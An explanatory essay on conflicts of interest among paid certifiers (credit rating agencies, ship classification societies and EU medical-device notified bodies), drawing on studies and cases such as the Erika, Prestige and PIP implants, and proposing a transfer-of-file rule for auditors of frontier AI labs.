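Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012) added the possibility that agencies lie. In its model, an agency privately receives a signal that an investment is good or bad, then offers the issuer a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. Some investors are sophisticated, and others trust ratings completely. The inequality V > d × L describes the choice facing an agency that sees a bad signal. It can report that signal and lose the fee, or report a good one and risk its reputation if the investment fails.

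Two results in "The Credit Ratings Game", by Bolton and colleagues, fit the years before 2008. Agencies have more reason to inflate ratings when many investors are trusting, because those investors pay more for a highly rated asset and the agency can charge more for the rating. Agencies also have more reason to do so in a boom, when fewer investments fail and inflated ratings are less likely to be discovered. Competition can make the problem worse by giving issuers another agency to turn to. Bolton and colleagues found that agencies would have much less reason to inflate ratings if issuers paid before seeing a rating and had to disclose every rating they received.

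### What the studies measured

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Until July 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P charged investors, and Moody's ratings were higher on average. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the rise.

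S&P's ratings rose after it began charging issuers in 1974, but only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade or probably paid higher fees. This pattern is what one would expect if money influenced the ratings. It is harder to explain if S&P had been too strict before 1974 and became more accurate once issuers cooperated with it. The effect was small, about a fifth of a rating category. According to Jiang and colleagues, it lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

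For CDOs the distortion was much bigger. Griffin and Tang obtained one top agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and compared the share of each deal that the agency's main model would have rated AAA with the share that received AAA. The following figures are from their 2009 working version. The agency adjusted the AAA share upward in 84% of deals, and on average it added 12.1 percentage points. The deals that did worst in the model received the largest upward adjustments. In the lowest fifth, the model supported a AAA share of 42.6% and the agency allowed 69.4%. In the top fifth, the adjustment was essentially zero.

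Griffin and Tang found that the good reasons an analyst may have to depart from a model, such as an experienced manager or extra insurance, did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later had more severe downgrades, so the analysts' judgment appears to have made the ratings less accurate. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs that closed before April 2007 met the agency's own published default standard for AAA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had applied that standard and made no adjustments, the AAA slices would have averaged BBB.

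That study shows inflation but not what caused it. Griffin and Tang looked for the cause with Jordan Nickerson in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013). They found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If issuers had merely picked the more lenient of two honest agencies, the slices with one rating should have done worse. The agencies also adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This suggests that the agencies were relaxing their judgments to match each other, which Griffin and his coauthors call catering.

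By contrast, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that in a broader set of structured securities, tranches rated by S&P alone were more likely to be downgraded than those with a rating from Moody's or Fitch. They conclude that some shopping probably took place, but more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings, which left less opportunity for it. The two studies cover different products, and both mechanisms could have operated at once. The difference matters to a regulator because publishing every preliminary rating would expose shopping but do much less about agencies that had already converged on a lenient standard.

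Researchers have also tested whether competition between agencies lowers the quality of ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries in which Fitch had taken different amounts of business from Moody's and S&P. Where Fitch's share of corporate ratings rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings tracked bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. But Fitch did not expand into industries at random, and when Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence from corporate ratings that competition lowers quality is therefore weaker than the evidence on the effect of who pays.

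Rating agencies seem to favour large clients. Efing and Hau found in *Structured Debt Ratings* (2015) that agencies rated asset-backed and mortgage-backed securities more favourably when the issuer gave them more business, even after accounting for lasting differences between issuers and many measures of credit risk. The favours were larger for very complex deals and during the credit boom. Complexity gave agencies more discretion and made favours harder to detect.

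Individual analysts may be lenient towards a company because they hope to work there, a conflict that would remain even if the agency removed every conflict over fees. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared the ratings that analysts gave their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, before and after the period leading up to the move. The departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, but the study found no sign that they inflated the ratings of other companies they covered. The prospect of the job is therefore a likelier explanation than general optimism, which would have raised all their ratings.

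### How much was honest error

The agencies' main defence was that hardly anyone foresaw the crash. Deven Sharma, then president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that homeowners, banks, regulators and investors had all failed to anticipate it. He also said that SEC examiners had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang, who quote this testimony, agree that the examiners' direct evidence was thin, mostly a few embarrassing emails out of more than two million.

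The models also relied on data from years when house prices were rising, and they underestimated how many borrowers across the country would default together. A CDO built from BBB slices magnified that mistake, because a national fall in house prices could wipe out most of the pool at once. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake, and many banks that bought AAA slices with their own money evidently did.

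But poor models and commercial incentives are hard to separate. In a written statement to the Senate in 2010, Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, put the lack of SEC oversight first among the causes of the failure. He also told the investigators that S&P hadn't spent enough on better data and analysis because it already rated most mortgage deals, often 92% or more, and a better model would not have brought in more revenue. If this is right, the way S&P earned its money caused some of the bad modelling, even if nobody there wanted a false AAA.

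Defenders of issuer-pays also point out that ratings still put securities in the right order. *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the American think tank PPI, found that higher ratings went with lower ten-year default rates even for mortgage securities and CDOs, and argued that the alternatives to issuer-pays would produce a weaker signal. But ratings can be in the right order and still be severely inflated, for example if AAA slices default far more often than a AAA rating is supposed to allow and BBB slices default more often still. Such inflation misleads a bank or pension fund whose rules permit only AAA debt, because it relies on the grade itself.

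Corporate bond ratings held up better through the crisis. Agencies had decades of experience with companies' accounts, and thousands of corporate issuers each supplied a small part of their income, whereas a few investment banks brought them a stream of mortgage deals. But corporate ratings have the problem too. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied companies with loans whose interest rate depends on their credit rating. Agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade these companies when a downgrade would have raised their borrowing costs, and the effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. The effect persisted after the large agencies settled with the US government over their earlier conduct.

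In 2010 Congress strengthened the rules on conflicts of interest and internal controls and required the SEC to examine every agency each year. It also considered having a public board assign raters to structured deals, but the SEC never put that into effect. In 2013 the examinations found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, and that four smaller ones had not kept analysts separate from the business side (Carrier Management, 2013).

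### Private ratings for insurers

The latest dispute concerns private letter ratings, which go only to the party that paid for them and a limited group of others, usually under a confidentiality agreement. American life insurers use these ratings for private credit, meaning loans and bonds that don't trade on public markets. Their privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion at the end of 2025, or about 12% of their bond portfolios, according to Institutional Investor.

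An insurer has a direct financial reason to want its bonds rated highly, because regulators make it set aside less capital against possible losses on higher-rated bonds. For a $100 million bond rated BBB, the insurer sets aside about $1.5 million, less than half of what it would need at BB+, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026).

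That article covers a study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School. They found that assets with a private rating were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as assets with the same public rating, a gap equivalent to two or three rating notches. Loss rates were below 1% in both groups, but the years studied were relatively benign. When a bond moved from a grade assigned by the insurance regulators' own staff to a private rating, its rating rose more than four times as often as it fell.

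*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives a more cautious estimate. New bonds with private ratings paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than comparable bonds with public ratings. That gap could overstate the hidden risk, because investors also demand extra interest on bonds that are hard to sell, and ratings aren't supposed to measure how easily a bond sells. The paper therefore looked at actual defaults between 2020 and 2025 and found inflation of about one notch overall and three notches among investment-grade bonds.

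Researchers also tested why insurers use private ratings. In 2017 regulators proposed new capital charges that would cost some insurers more than others. The insurers facing larger increases adopted private ratings faster, whereas both groups should have adopted them at a similar pace if confidentiality were the only attraction.

In this study the investor paid for the rating, and the rating was still inflated. Changing who pays helps only if the new payer wants an accurate rating. Reformers often suggest that investors should pay because they bear the losses, but an insurer also gains immediately from lower capital requirements, while the losses may come years later and fall partly on policyholders.

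The agencies dispute these findings. Morningstar DBRS told reporters that the Columbia paper contained "egregious errors" and treated all agencies alike. The second point has some merit, since the data didn't identify which agency rated the assets that suffered losses. KBRA's *Private and Public Ratings* (2026) reports that the agency's private and public ratings have been almost equally stable, at 96.1% and 96%. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because an agency that avoids downgrades will have stable ratings whatever happens to the borrowers. The Columbia researchers found that agencies downgraded privately rated bonds less often even though those bonds suffered more losses.

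Regulators have tried to check the ratings themselves. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state insurance regulators, once issued a report comparing its staff's grades for 109 securities with later private ratings, which were three notches higher on average. It withdrew the report after the industry objected. In 2024 it gave its valuation office the power to challenge individual ratings from January 2026, but KBRA reports that the start has been delayed. By September 2026 the NAIC was planning further checks on ratings as part of tighter solvency rules for insurers' private credit, according to *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026).

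The SEC also enforces a limit on how much an agency can depend on one client. An agency may not issue or maintain a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. Egan-Jones, a smaller agency prominent in private ratings, asked for an exemption because an insurer had ordered an unusually large number of ratings in late 2025. The SEC refused in March 2026, reasoning that such a client could exert substantial influence because the agency would suffer if the client left. The SEC had already found in 2022 that Egan-Jones broke the same rule, a finding the firm neither admitted nor denied.

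A 10% limit requires an agency to have at least eleven paying clients. A rating agency can easily find eleven in a market with thousands of borrowers, but a certifier that worked only for frontier labs would struggle to find so many. The SEC exempted two newcomers, now known as KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, from the limit for several years while they built their business, on the grounds that more competition would improve ratings.

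In August 2026 the SEC also declined to let Egan-Jones register to rate asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones (2026) responded that it expected to address the SEC's concerns and that its existing registrations were unaffected. The SEC's March order raises a further concern about private ratings, the firm's main business. Rivals and investors can notice a pattern of generous grades when an agency publishes its ratings, but the SEC observed that people outside the deal have little information to help them spot a problem with private ones.

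## Ship classification societies and owners who change class

A shipowner who dislikes a certifier's demands can take the ship to another certifier, much as a bond issuer can try another rating agency. Unlike rating agencies, however, the leading ship certifiers have agreed that an owner who switches still has to complete any outstanding repairs.

### Working for the owner and the flag state

A classification society writes technical rules for building and maintaining ships, then inspects ships against them. A ship that complies is "in class", and its owner receives a class certificate. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a large non-profit society, inspects ships in five-year cycles, according to a US appeals court's ruling in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2d Cir. 2012). Once per cycle, its surveyors carry out a Special Survey, examining the inside of the tanks and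 measuring the thickness of the steel with ultrasound. They also do a smaller survey each year and an intermediate one halfway through the cycle. If they find a fault, the society can impose a condition of class, a repair or further inspection that the owner must complete by a deadline to keep the certificate.

The owner pays for these surveys, but societies also work for flag states, the countries where ships are registered. International conventions require ships to carry statutory certificates covering safety and pollution, and many flag states authorise societies to issue them. Surveyors typically do the class and statutory surveys on the same visit, so one who is lenient with a paying client may also be lenient in the inspection done for the government.

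A merchant ship can hardly trade without class, because insurers rely on the class certificate when deciding whether to cover a ship, and charterers when deciding whether to hire one. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* claimed that many shipping companies take no action on safety unless a society threatens to withdraw class. That threat is weaker if the owner can move to another society, and societies do compete for ships. ABS's *Transfer of Classification*, a page for shipowners, offers several extra services free to any ship that transfers in.

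### The Erika

The *Erika* was a Maltese-flagged tanker built in 1975. Four societies had classed it at different times, most recently Italy's RINA. According to a case summary from CMI, an international association of maritime lawyers, the ship's owner had left a management company, Panship, to maintain the ship and obtain its class and certificates. RINA surveyed the ship in 1999. That December, the ship broke up off Brittany, and its oil polluted several hundred kilometres of coast.

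Two months later RINA published the findings of its own inquiry. According to MarineLink's *RINA Says Hull Crack Caused Erika's Doom* (2000), RINA thought that a small structural failure or leak low in the hull had led to cracking and then collapse. Experts appointed by the French courts blamed severe corrosion inside the No. 2 ballast tanks, which hold seawater to keep a ship stable. The insurer ITIC reports that they concluded the corrosion was far worse than a society should accept and that RINA should have been able to detect it in 1999.

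The companies also disputed who was to blame. Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship, pointed to the owners and to RINA's certificate. The Paris appeal court found that poor maintenance had caused the corrosion and that Total had not inspected the ship properly either, according to The Maritime Executive (2011). In September 2012 France's highest court held Total, RINA and the heads of the owning and managing companies criminally liable for the pollution, according to *A sea change*, by the marine insurer Gard.

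The experts' findings are strong evidence of a false pass, but they don't show why it happened. RINA's surveyors may have been careless, or RINA may have wanted to keep the client. The number of societies also doesn't prove that earlier owners had switched the ship between them to avoid repairs.

### The Prestige

ABS classed the tanker *Prestige* from its launch in 1976 until it sank in 2002, so the case shows what can go wrong when a client stays with the same society.

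In 1997 ABS had the ship on an internal watch list of vessels that port authorities had detained more than once. The next year an ABS surveyor recommended downgrading the recorded condition of some ballast tanks so that surveyors would examine them annually. ABS did not follow the recommendation. Spain later alleged that in 2000 the ABS office in Dubai had also failed to support a surveyor who disagreed with the ship's operators about its condition.

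After the *Erika* sank, ABS proposed that the leading societies tighten their rules together. It wanted annual inspections inside the ballast tanks of ships over 15 years old, two surveyors at major surveys, and computer analysis of metal fatigue in older ships. In a press release, ABS called for these changes "immediately". The other societies rejected, weakened or delayed them, and ABS did not impose any of them alone. The Second Circuit does not explain why, but one plausible reason is that ABS would have lost old tankers to its rivals. ABS also announced a review of its survey records for 900 older ships but never carried it out in any meaningful way.

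The final surveys went as follows:

- **April–May 2001:** ABS carried out the ship's fifth Special Survey in Guangzhou, China, with only one surveyor present at a time. On 24 May its headquarters in Houston renewed the class certificate, having seen a summary of the steel measurements but not the full report.
- **July 2001:** The rule requiring two surveyors took effect.
- **October 2001:** After another tanker suffered a major structural failure, ABS concluded that surveyors should inspect tanks used for both cargo and ballast every year on certain older tankers. It had not yet changed its rules when the next survey took place.
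- **May 2002:** An ABS surveyor completed the last annual survey, in the United Arab Emirates, and kept the ship in class after some repairs. The surveyor did not inspect the tank where the fatal failure later began.
- **November 2002:** The hull failed on the 13th, and the ship sank off northwestern Spain six days later.

ABS also had fatigue analyses of two tankers built to essentially the same plans as the *Prestige*, done by a subsidiary that sold this service to owners as an optional extra. ABS did not give the results to its surveyors. Its chief surveyor testified that fatigue on one ship may not appear on a sister ship, because cargoes, routes and water temperatures differ.

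Spain sued ABS and lost. The court found no evidence that ABS had been reckless, and left open whether a classification society owes coastal states a duty of care. Spain had not argued that ordinary negligence was enough for liability, so the court didn't decide whether ABS had been negligent. The two sides still disputed whether the 2001 survey was adequate and whether ABS had ignored a warning the ship's captain faxed in August 2002.

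### Which ships change flag and class

Port states, the countries whose ports a ship visits, can inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. Their inspectors choose ships partly by flag and classification society, so an owner can try to reduce inspections by changing either. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, tested this idea with six years of inspection data on 7,500 vessels. They modelled changes of flag and class together, because the same owner may tend to make both.

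Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and class, and ships that had changed before were more likely to do so again. We would expect this pattern if some owners were trying to escape scrutiny, but ships in poor condition may also change hands more often, and a new owner may prefer a different society for ordinary business reasons. The finding doesn't show that the new societies were more lenient.

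Ships' inspection records differ between societies. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009) studied 26,515 inspections around the Indian Ocean between 2002 and 2006 in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*. The ship's age contributed 40% to their explanation of detentions, and the society that inspected it for the flag state contributed 31%. Some societies may have been lax, or may have attracted worse ships.

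### Unfinished repairs follow the ship

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), to which the leading societies belong, has detailed rules for ships that change class. Under IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), a transfer works like this:

1. The owner asks a new society to accept the ship and authorises it to obtain the ship's status from the old one. The new society must notify the old one within two working days.
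2. The old society has two working days to send a list of overdue surveys and conditions of class, with their deadlines. It has a month to make all its survey records available, including measurements of the steel.
3. Someone must deal with everything overdue before the new society issues even an interim certificate. On a ship under 15 years old, the new society may check the work. On an older ship, the old society must do so.
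4. The new society surveys the ship itself, even if the records show that everything is up to date. A ship aged 20 or more needs the equivalent of a full Special Survey.
5. The new society reports back on how the owner satisfied each demand. If the old society has clear grounds to think that the new one broke the rules, it must raise its concerns.

Conditions that aren't yet overdue keep their original deadlines. The duties also continue for six months after a ship leaves class, so an owner can't escape them by spending a few weeks without a society.

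The procedure's second step has a weak point. If the old society doesn't send the ship's status within three working days, the new one may rely on a copy supplied by the owner. The conditions still apply, but the owner controls what the new society sees at first. Records can also go missing. IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025) reports that European officials were concerned that essential plans of passenger ships, such as those for fire protection, were not always available after a transfer. IACS responded by requiring owners to submit more plans from January 2026.

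The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009) sets a similar rule in binding EU law, with the stated purpose of stopping ships from changing class to avoid necessary repairs. The old society must hand over the ship's "complete history file". Societies must also report transfers and withdrawals of class within 72 hours to the database that European port inspectors use.

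Flag states can go further. The Liberia Maritime Authority's *Change of Class* (2025) requires the old society to complete overdue surveys and close all conditions of class before a transfer, whatever the ship's age. If an owner can't meet a condition in time, only the authority can allow a delay.

Port inspections provide a separate check. The Paris MoU, a group of 26 European countries and Canada that coordinates inspections, already published lists ranking flags by performance, and in 2012 it added one for classification societies (Laursen, 2012, *Flag and Class*). Owners of good ships may now leave a society whose ships often fail inspections, because they don't want inspectors to single them out. The Motorship's *IACS highlights leavers* reports that IACS also began publishing a monthly list of ships that had lost class, with the reasons.

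The transfer rules reduce V in the inequality V > d × L, because a society that demands an expensive repair is less likely to lose the client over it if the next society must demand the same repair. Port inspections raise d, because officials whom the owner doesn't pay may discover a false pass.

But the owner still chooses and pays the society. The transfer rules don't stop an owner from leaving over price, slow service or a feeling that the surveyors are too fussy. They also help only with faults that the old society recorded. If RINA's surveyors missed corrosion on the *Erika*, a perfect transfer of their records would have passed on the same mistake, and only a fresh survey could have caught it.

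Detentions of ships that fail inspections have risen by about 70% in five years, while the number of inspections has stayed flat, according to a study by the safety-equipment supplier Survitec covered in The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet*. Most of the ships had been detained only once, so a few bad owners can't explain the rise. But the rise doesn't by itself show that classification societies have become more lenient, because inspectors may have become stricter and some faults develop between surveys.

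### Tankers outside the system

The transfer procedure binds only societies that are subject to checks under IACS's quality scheme. An owner can avoid the previous society's demands by moving to a society outside the scheme, because the procedure doesn't require that society to ask for the file.

The tankers that have carried sanctioned oil since 2022 show how far owners can move from the usual checks. IACS expelled the Russian register in March 2022, but the register could go on classing ships. Owners can also change flag easily. Lloyd's List's *Flag hopping hits unprecedented levels among sanctioned fleet* reports that 36% of the vessels that governments sanctioned in 2025 had already changed flag, and that the average time before the first change had fallen from 85 days to 45. These figures don't count changes of society, but a ship that changes flag needs new statutory certificates, and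 its new flag state decides which societies may issue them. An owner can therefore look for a flag that accepts a less demanding society.

Port inspectors have little influence over tankers that avoid their ports. Many of these tankers left their classification societies because of sanctions rather than to avoid repairs, so they are imperfect evidence about certifier shopping. But they show that a transfer rule needs somebody outside the certifiers' association to refuse worthless certificates.

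### A transfer-of-file rule for AI labs

A state could apply the same idea to frontier labs.

| Rule for ships | Possible rule for labs |
|---|---|
| The old society sends unfinished demands first, then its full records | The old certifier sends its open findings first, then its test results and working papers |
| The new society can't issue a certificate while demands are overdue | The new certifier can't issue a favourable report while findings are overdue |
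| On older ships, the old society checks the overdue work | For the most capable models, the old certifier checks the overdue work |
| The new society does its own survey | The new certifier repeats the most important tests |
| Duties last for six months after a ship leaves class | A gap between certifiers doesn't cancel open findings |

Suppose a certifier finds that a lab tested whether an early version of a model could help with biological weapons but never tested the version it released. The certifier tells the lab to test the released version by June, but the lab changes certifiers in May. Today the new certifier might not learn of the demand unless the lab mentioned it. Under a transfer-of-file rule, it would receive the finding and the deadline before it started work, so the lab would gain little by switching.

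Labs replace models much faster than owners replace ships, so findings would have to attach to the lab as well as to the model. Otherwise a lab could close a finding by retiring the model, then repeat the mistake with its successor. Certifiers would also need adequate records to hand over, and Illinois's limits on note-taking and copying could leave an outgoing auditor with little to send. One solution would be for the lab to hold a full file that only its auditors could change.

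Disagreements between AI certifiers would be harder to settle than those in shipping. IACS members share many technical requirements, so one society can usually tell what another meant by a demand for thicker steel. Without agreed criteria, a new AI certifier might honestly think that its predecessor's finding was wrong. It should be free to reject the finding, but it should have to give written reasons to both the old certifier and the state, so that a certifier friendly to the lab could not drop an unwelcome finding without their knowledge.

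The rule would suit Illinois best, because its yearly audits will be compulsory. Illinois would still have to give some public body the power to reject an audit that ignored the old file. Under California's voluntary scheme, a lab could escape an awkward finding by giving up certification, whereas few shipowners can do without class.

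## Notified bodies under EU product law and their supervisors

Just as shipowners can choose a flag as well as a classification society, manufacturers in the European Union can choose a certifier licensed in any member state, and its approval allows a product to be sold throughout the EU. Patients in Spain may therefore depend on a medical device certifier in Poland, and on how closely Polish officials supervise it.

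### A certificate valid in every member state

A manufacturer attaches the CE mark to declare that its product meets EU legal requirements. It can do this on its own authority for many low-risk products, but for riskier ones it must first hire a notified body. This is a certifier, usually private, that a national authority has designated for that type of product and reported ("notified") to the European Commission. The manufacturer can choose any suitable notified body in the EU and pays its fees.

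Medical devices have been the hardest test of this system. EU rules divide them into four classes, from class I (such as sticking plasters) to class III (such as hip replacements and breast implants). *Notified bodies* (Cohen 2012), an article in the medical journal BMJ, contrasts the European system with the American one, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency, decides whether a company may sell a device.

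A notified body that demands more evidence than its rivals risks losing business to them. Losing a single client rarely matters much, since Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). But a reputation for being difficult could drive away many of these companies.

The national authorities that designate and supervise notified bodies also have a reason to be lenient. Suppose a country has 2% of the EU's population, and its notified bodies certify devices that sell evenly across the union. About 98% of the patients harmed by a bad device will live elsewhere, while the country keeps all the jobs and tax revenue from its notified bodies. If its officials become stricter, manufacturers can switch to a notified body in another member state.

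This argument rests on incentives, and it is hard to prove that any government was deliberately lenient with its certifiers. There is better evidence that standards differ. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) reports that notified bodies and national authorities still apply the same rules in different ways. Team-NB (2025), an association of notified bodies, has asked for central oversight and uniform assessment of its members. Some of the differences may reflect national authorities' skills and staffing more than competition for business.

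### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial-grade silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants.

PIP had chosen the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. Under the rules of the time, the notified body had to approve the design dossier and certify the manufacturer's quality management system (GMP Review, 2012). TÜV Rheinland therefore examined documents that described a safe implant and procedures for making it. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, the company's role was to verify those procedures, not to test finished products.

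The EU's Court of Justice later recorded that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. In that period TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had any implants examined. The rules allowed unannounced visits but did not require them.

Purchase records could have exposed the fraud. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* reports that a French court thought a proper review of PIP's accounts would have shown it was buying too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made. In an invented example, 100,000 implants containing 300 grams each need 30 tonnes of gel. If the invoices cover only 10 tonnes of the approved brand, the rest must have come from elsewhere.

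An appeals court overturned that judgment, and French courts later disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2017 one court said "the slightest unannounced inspection" would easily have detected the fraud (Medical Xpress, 2017). TÜV Rheinland replied that it had done its job diligently and followed the regulations.

Other notified bodies also defended TÜV Rheinland. Team-NB's director told Clinica (2015) that the rules did not instruct notified bodies to focus on detecting intentional fraud, which a manufacturer can hide, and that audits took only two or three days a year. PIP hid its materials from TÜV Rheinland, and the courts convicted its managers of defrauding the certifier, so this isn't a clear case of capture. But the client-pays model may still have contributed to the failure, because a notified body that insisted on checking invoices and testing implants would have cost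 more than a rival that only read the paperwork.

Governments also missed chances to stop PIP. The FDA inspected its factory in May 2000 and found irregularities, and PIP lost its US marketing permit as a result, according to Lampert (2012). In June 2001 French inspectors found many departures from the rules. They accepted PIP's explanations, sample implants passed their tests, and they scheduled no further inspections for the following years. According to a chronology by the French regulator, ANSM (2020), the notified body "chosen by the Company" carried out the regulatory controls. In effect, the French authorities relied on a certifier that relied on PIP's documents.

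Public reports of defective implants appeared in 2006 and 2007. In late 2009 the French regulator noticed that more implants were rupturing. It inspected the factory in March 2010, discovered the substandard material and took the implants off the market. TÜV Rheinland then suspended its certificates. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that more than 16,000 women had had their implants removed by November 2013, although health officials in several countries did not think the implants were toxic or raised the risk of breast cancer.

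### The fake hip

In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested what notified bodies would accept. They invented a metal-on-metal hip replacement, the Changi TMH, based on a device that its maker had recalled worldwide over safety problems. Posing as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer, they showed it to 14 of the EU's 78 notified bodies for medical devices, in five countries, and asked for quotations.

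The investigators' dossier for the fake hip disclosed that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, but the design still passed a review, according to Medindia. *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (Medical Xpress, 2012) summarised the investigators' conclusion that some notified bodies cared more about attracting business than protecting patients.

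Notified bodies looked for business well beyond Europe. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes a meeting in a Seoul office block where an organisation offered EU certification. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that some notified bodies also offered advice on how to package products made elsewhere as locally manufactured. A certifier that gives such advice helps its client get around the rules the certifier is supposed to apply.

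The investigation doesn't show how common lax notified bodies were. A favourable view of the design was also not full approval, because the manufacturer of a class III device needs an audit of its quality system too, and the Changi had no factory. But a manufacturer only has to find one lax notified body, since that body's certificate is as valid as one from the strictest in Europe. If just 4 of the 78 had been lax, a manufacturer that approached 14 at random would have had a 55% chance of finding at least one.

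### Joint assessments and surprise audits

The Commission proposed new device regulations in September 2012, but they were years from taking effect. Citeline's *Surprise Inspections, And More, Coming Soon To The EU* reported that policymakers were under pressure to act sooner and planned to bring some reforms forward. In September 2013 the Commission tightened the rules for designating and supervising notified bodies, bringing experts from the Commission and other member states into the process. It also recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices.

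The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) in 2017, and it took effect on 26 May 2021. A companion regulation, the IVDR, covers tests on samples such as blood and took effect a year later. The MDR changed the system in several ways:

- **Joint assessment.** A team of experts from the Commission and other member states examines each would-be notified body alongside the national authority. The national authority still makes the designation, but it can no longer do so without outsiders looking at the applicant.
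- **Unannounced audits.** A notified body must visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years and test samples. In its surveillance of class III devices it must also, where appropriate, compare the quantity of materials bought with the quantity of devices made, the check that could have exposed PIP.
- **Staff rules.** A notified body needs enough expertise of its own, including clinical expertise, to judge the evidence. It may not sell consultancy to manufacturers or tie assessors' pay to results. A lead auditor should normally stop auditing the same manufacturer after three years.
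- **Limits on shopping.** A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another notified body refused.
- **Outside opinions.** For certain high-risk devices, an expert panel gives an opinion on the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

Joint assessment deals most directly with competition between governments. Visiting experts have much less to gain from an easy designation, since the jobs at stake are in another country and their own patients could receive the devices. The disclosure rule would also have made it riskier for a real manufacturer to use the fake-hip reporters' method, because a lenient notified body would have had to ignore a refusal it knew about. But manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

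### Fewer certifiers and a queue

The number of notified bodies fell from 78 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by the end of the 2010s. Each needed a new designation to work under the MDR. The first was designated in January 2019, and only about 20 had been designated when the regulation took effect in May 2021. By December 2025 there were 51 under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR, according to the European Commission.

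The new notified bodies faced a backlog from the start, because the stricter requirements also applied to devices already on the market. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for MDR certificates, and notified bodies had issued 1,990. The EU postponed the deadlines because it feared that hospitals would run out of critical devices. Older devices that meet certain conditions may now stay on the market without an MDR certificate until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class. The deadline for some IVDR products is the end of 2029.

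One reading of these figures is that reform restored rigour. Notified bodies that couldn't meet the new standard left or never got through the joint assessment, and those that remained had to demand better evidence. The Commission's evaluation supports part of this reading, finding that the regulations had strengthened device safety and performance, with stricter requirements for designating and overseeing notified bodies.

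Manufacturers and many governments stress the burdens of certification. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the same evaluation found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. Small companies may withdraw a useful device because certifying it again costs more than they expect to earn from it. Losing the device can also harm patients, though that harm is harder to trace to a certifier than the harm from a ruptured implant.

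Both readings can be true, and the number of notified bodies doesn't show how far each one is. A certifier may have left because it was lax, because it was small and couldn't afford the new procedures, or because the United Kingdom left the EU. The most useful evidence would be the share of false passes before and after the reform, but the evaluation's headline findings don't include those figures.

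Scarcity has mixed effects on capture. A notified body with a long queue can easily replace a lost client, so V, the future income at stake in the inequality V > d × L, is smaller. But officials will hesitate to suspend a certifier if hundreds of manufacturers have nowhere else to go. The shortage has already led to a proposal to loosen supervision. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* reports a plan to reassess notified bodies fully after five years instead of three, to give everyone involved more time for certification.

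### The proposal to revise the regulation

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify both regulations. It expects the changes to save €3.3 billion a year. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, written because the rules also apply in Northern Ireland, sets out the main changes to certification.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Valid for at most five years | Usually no expiry date, with periodic reviews |
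| Routine audits | Every year, on site | Every two years if there are no safety issues; remote where appropriate |
| Unannounced audits | Once per certification cycle | Only for cause |
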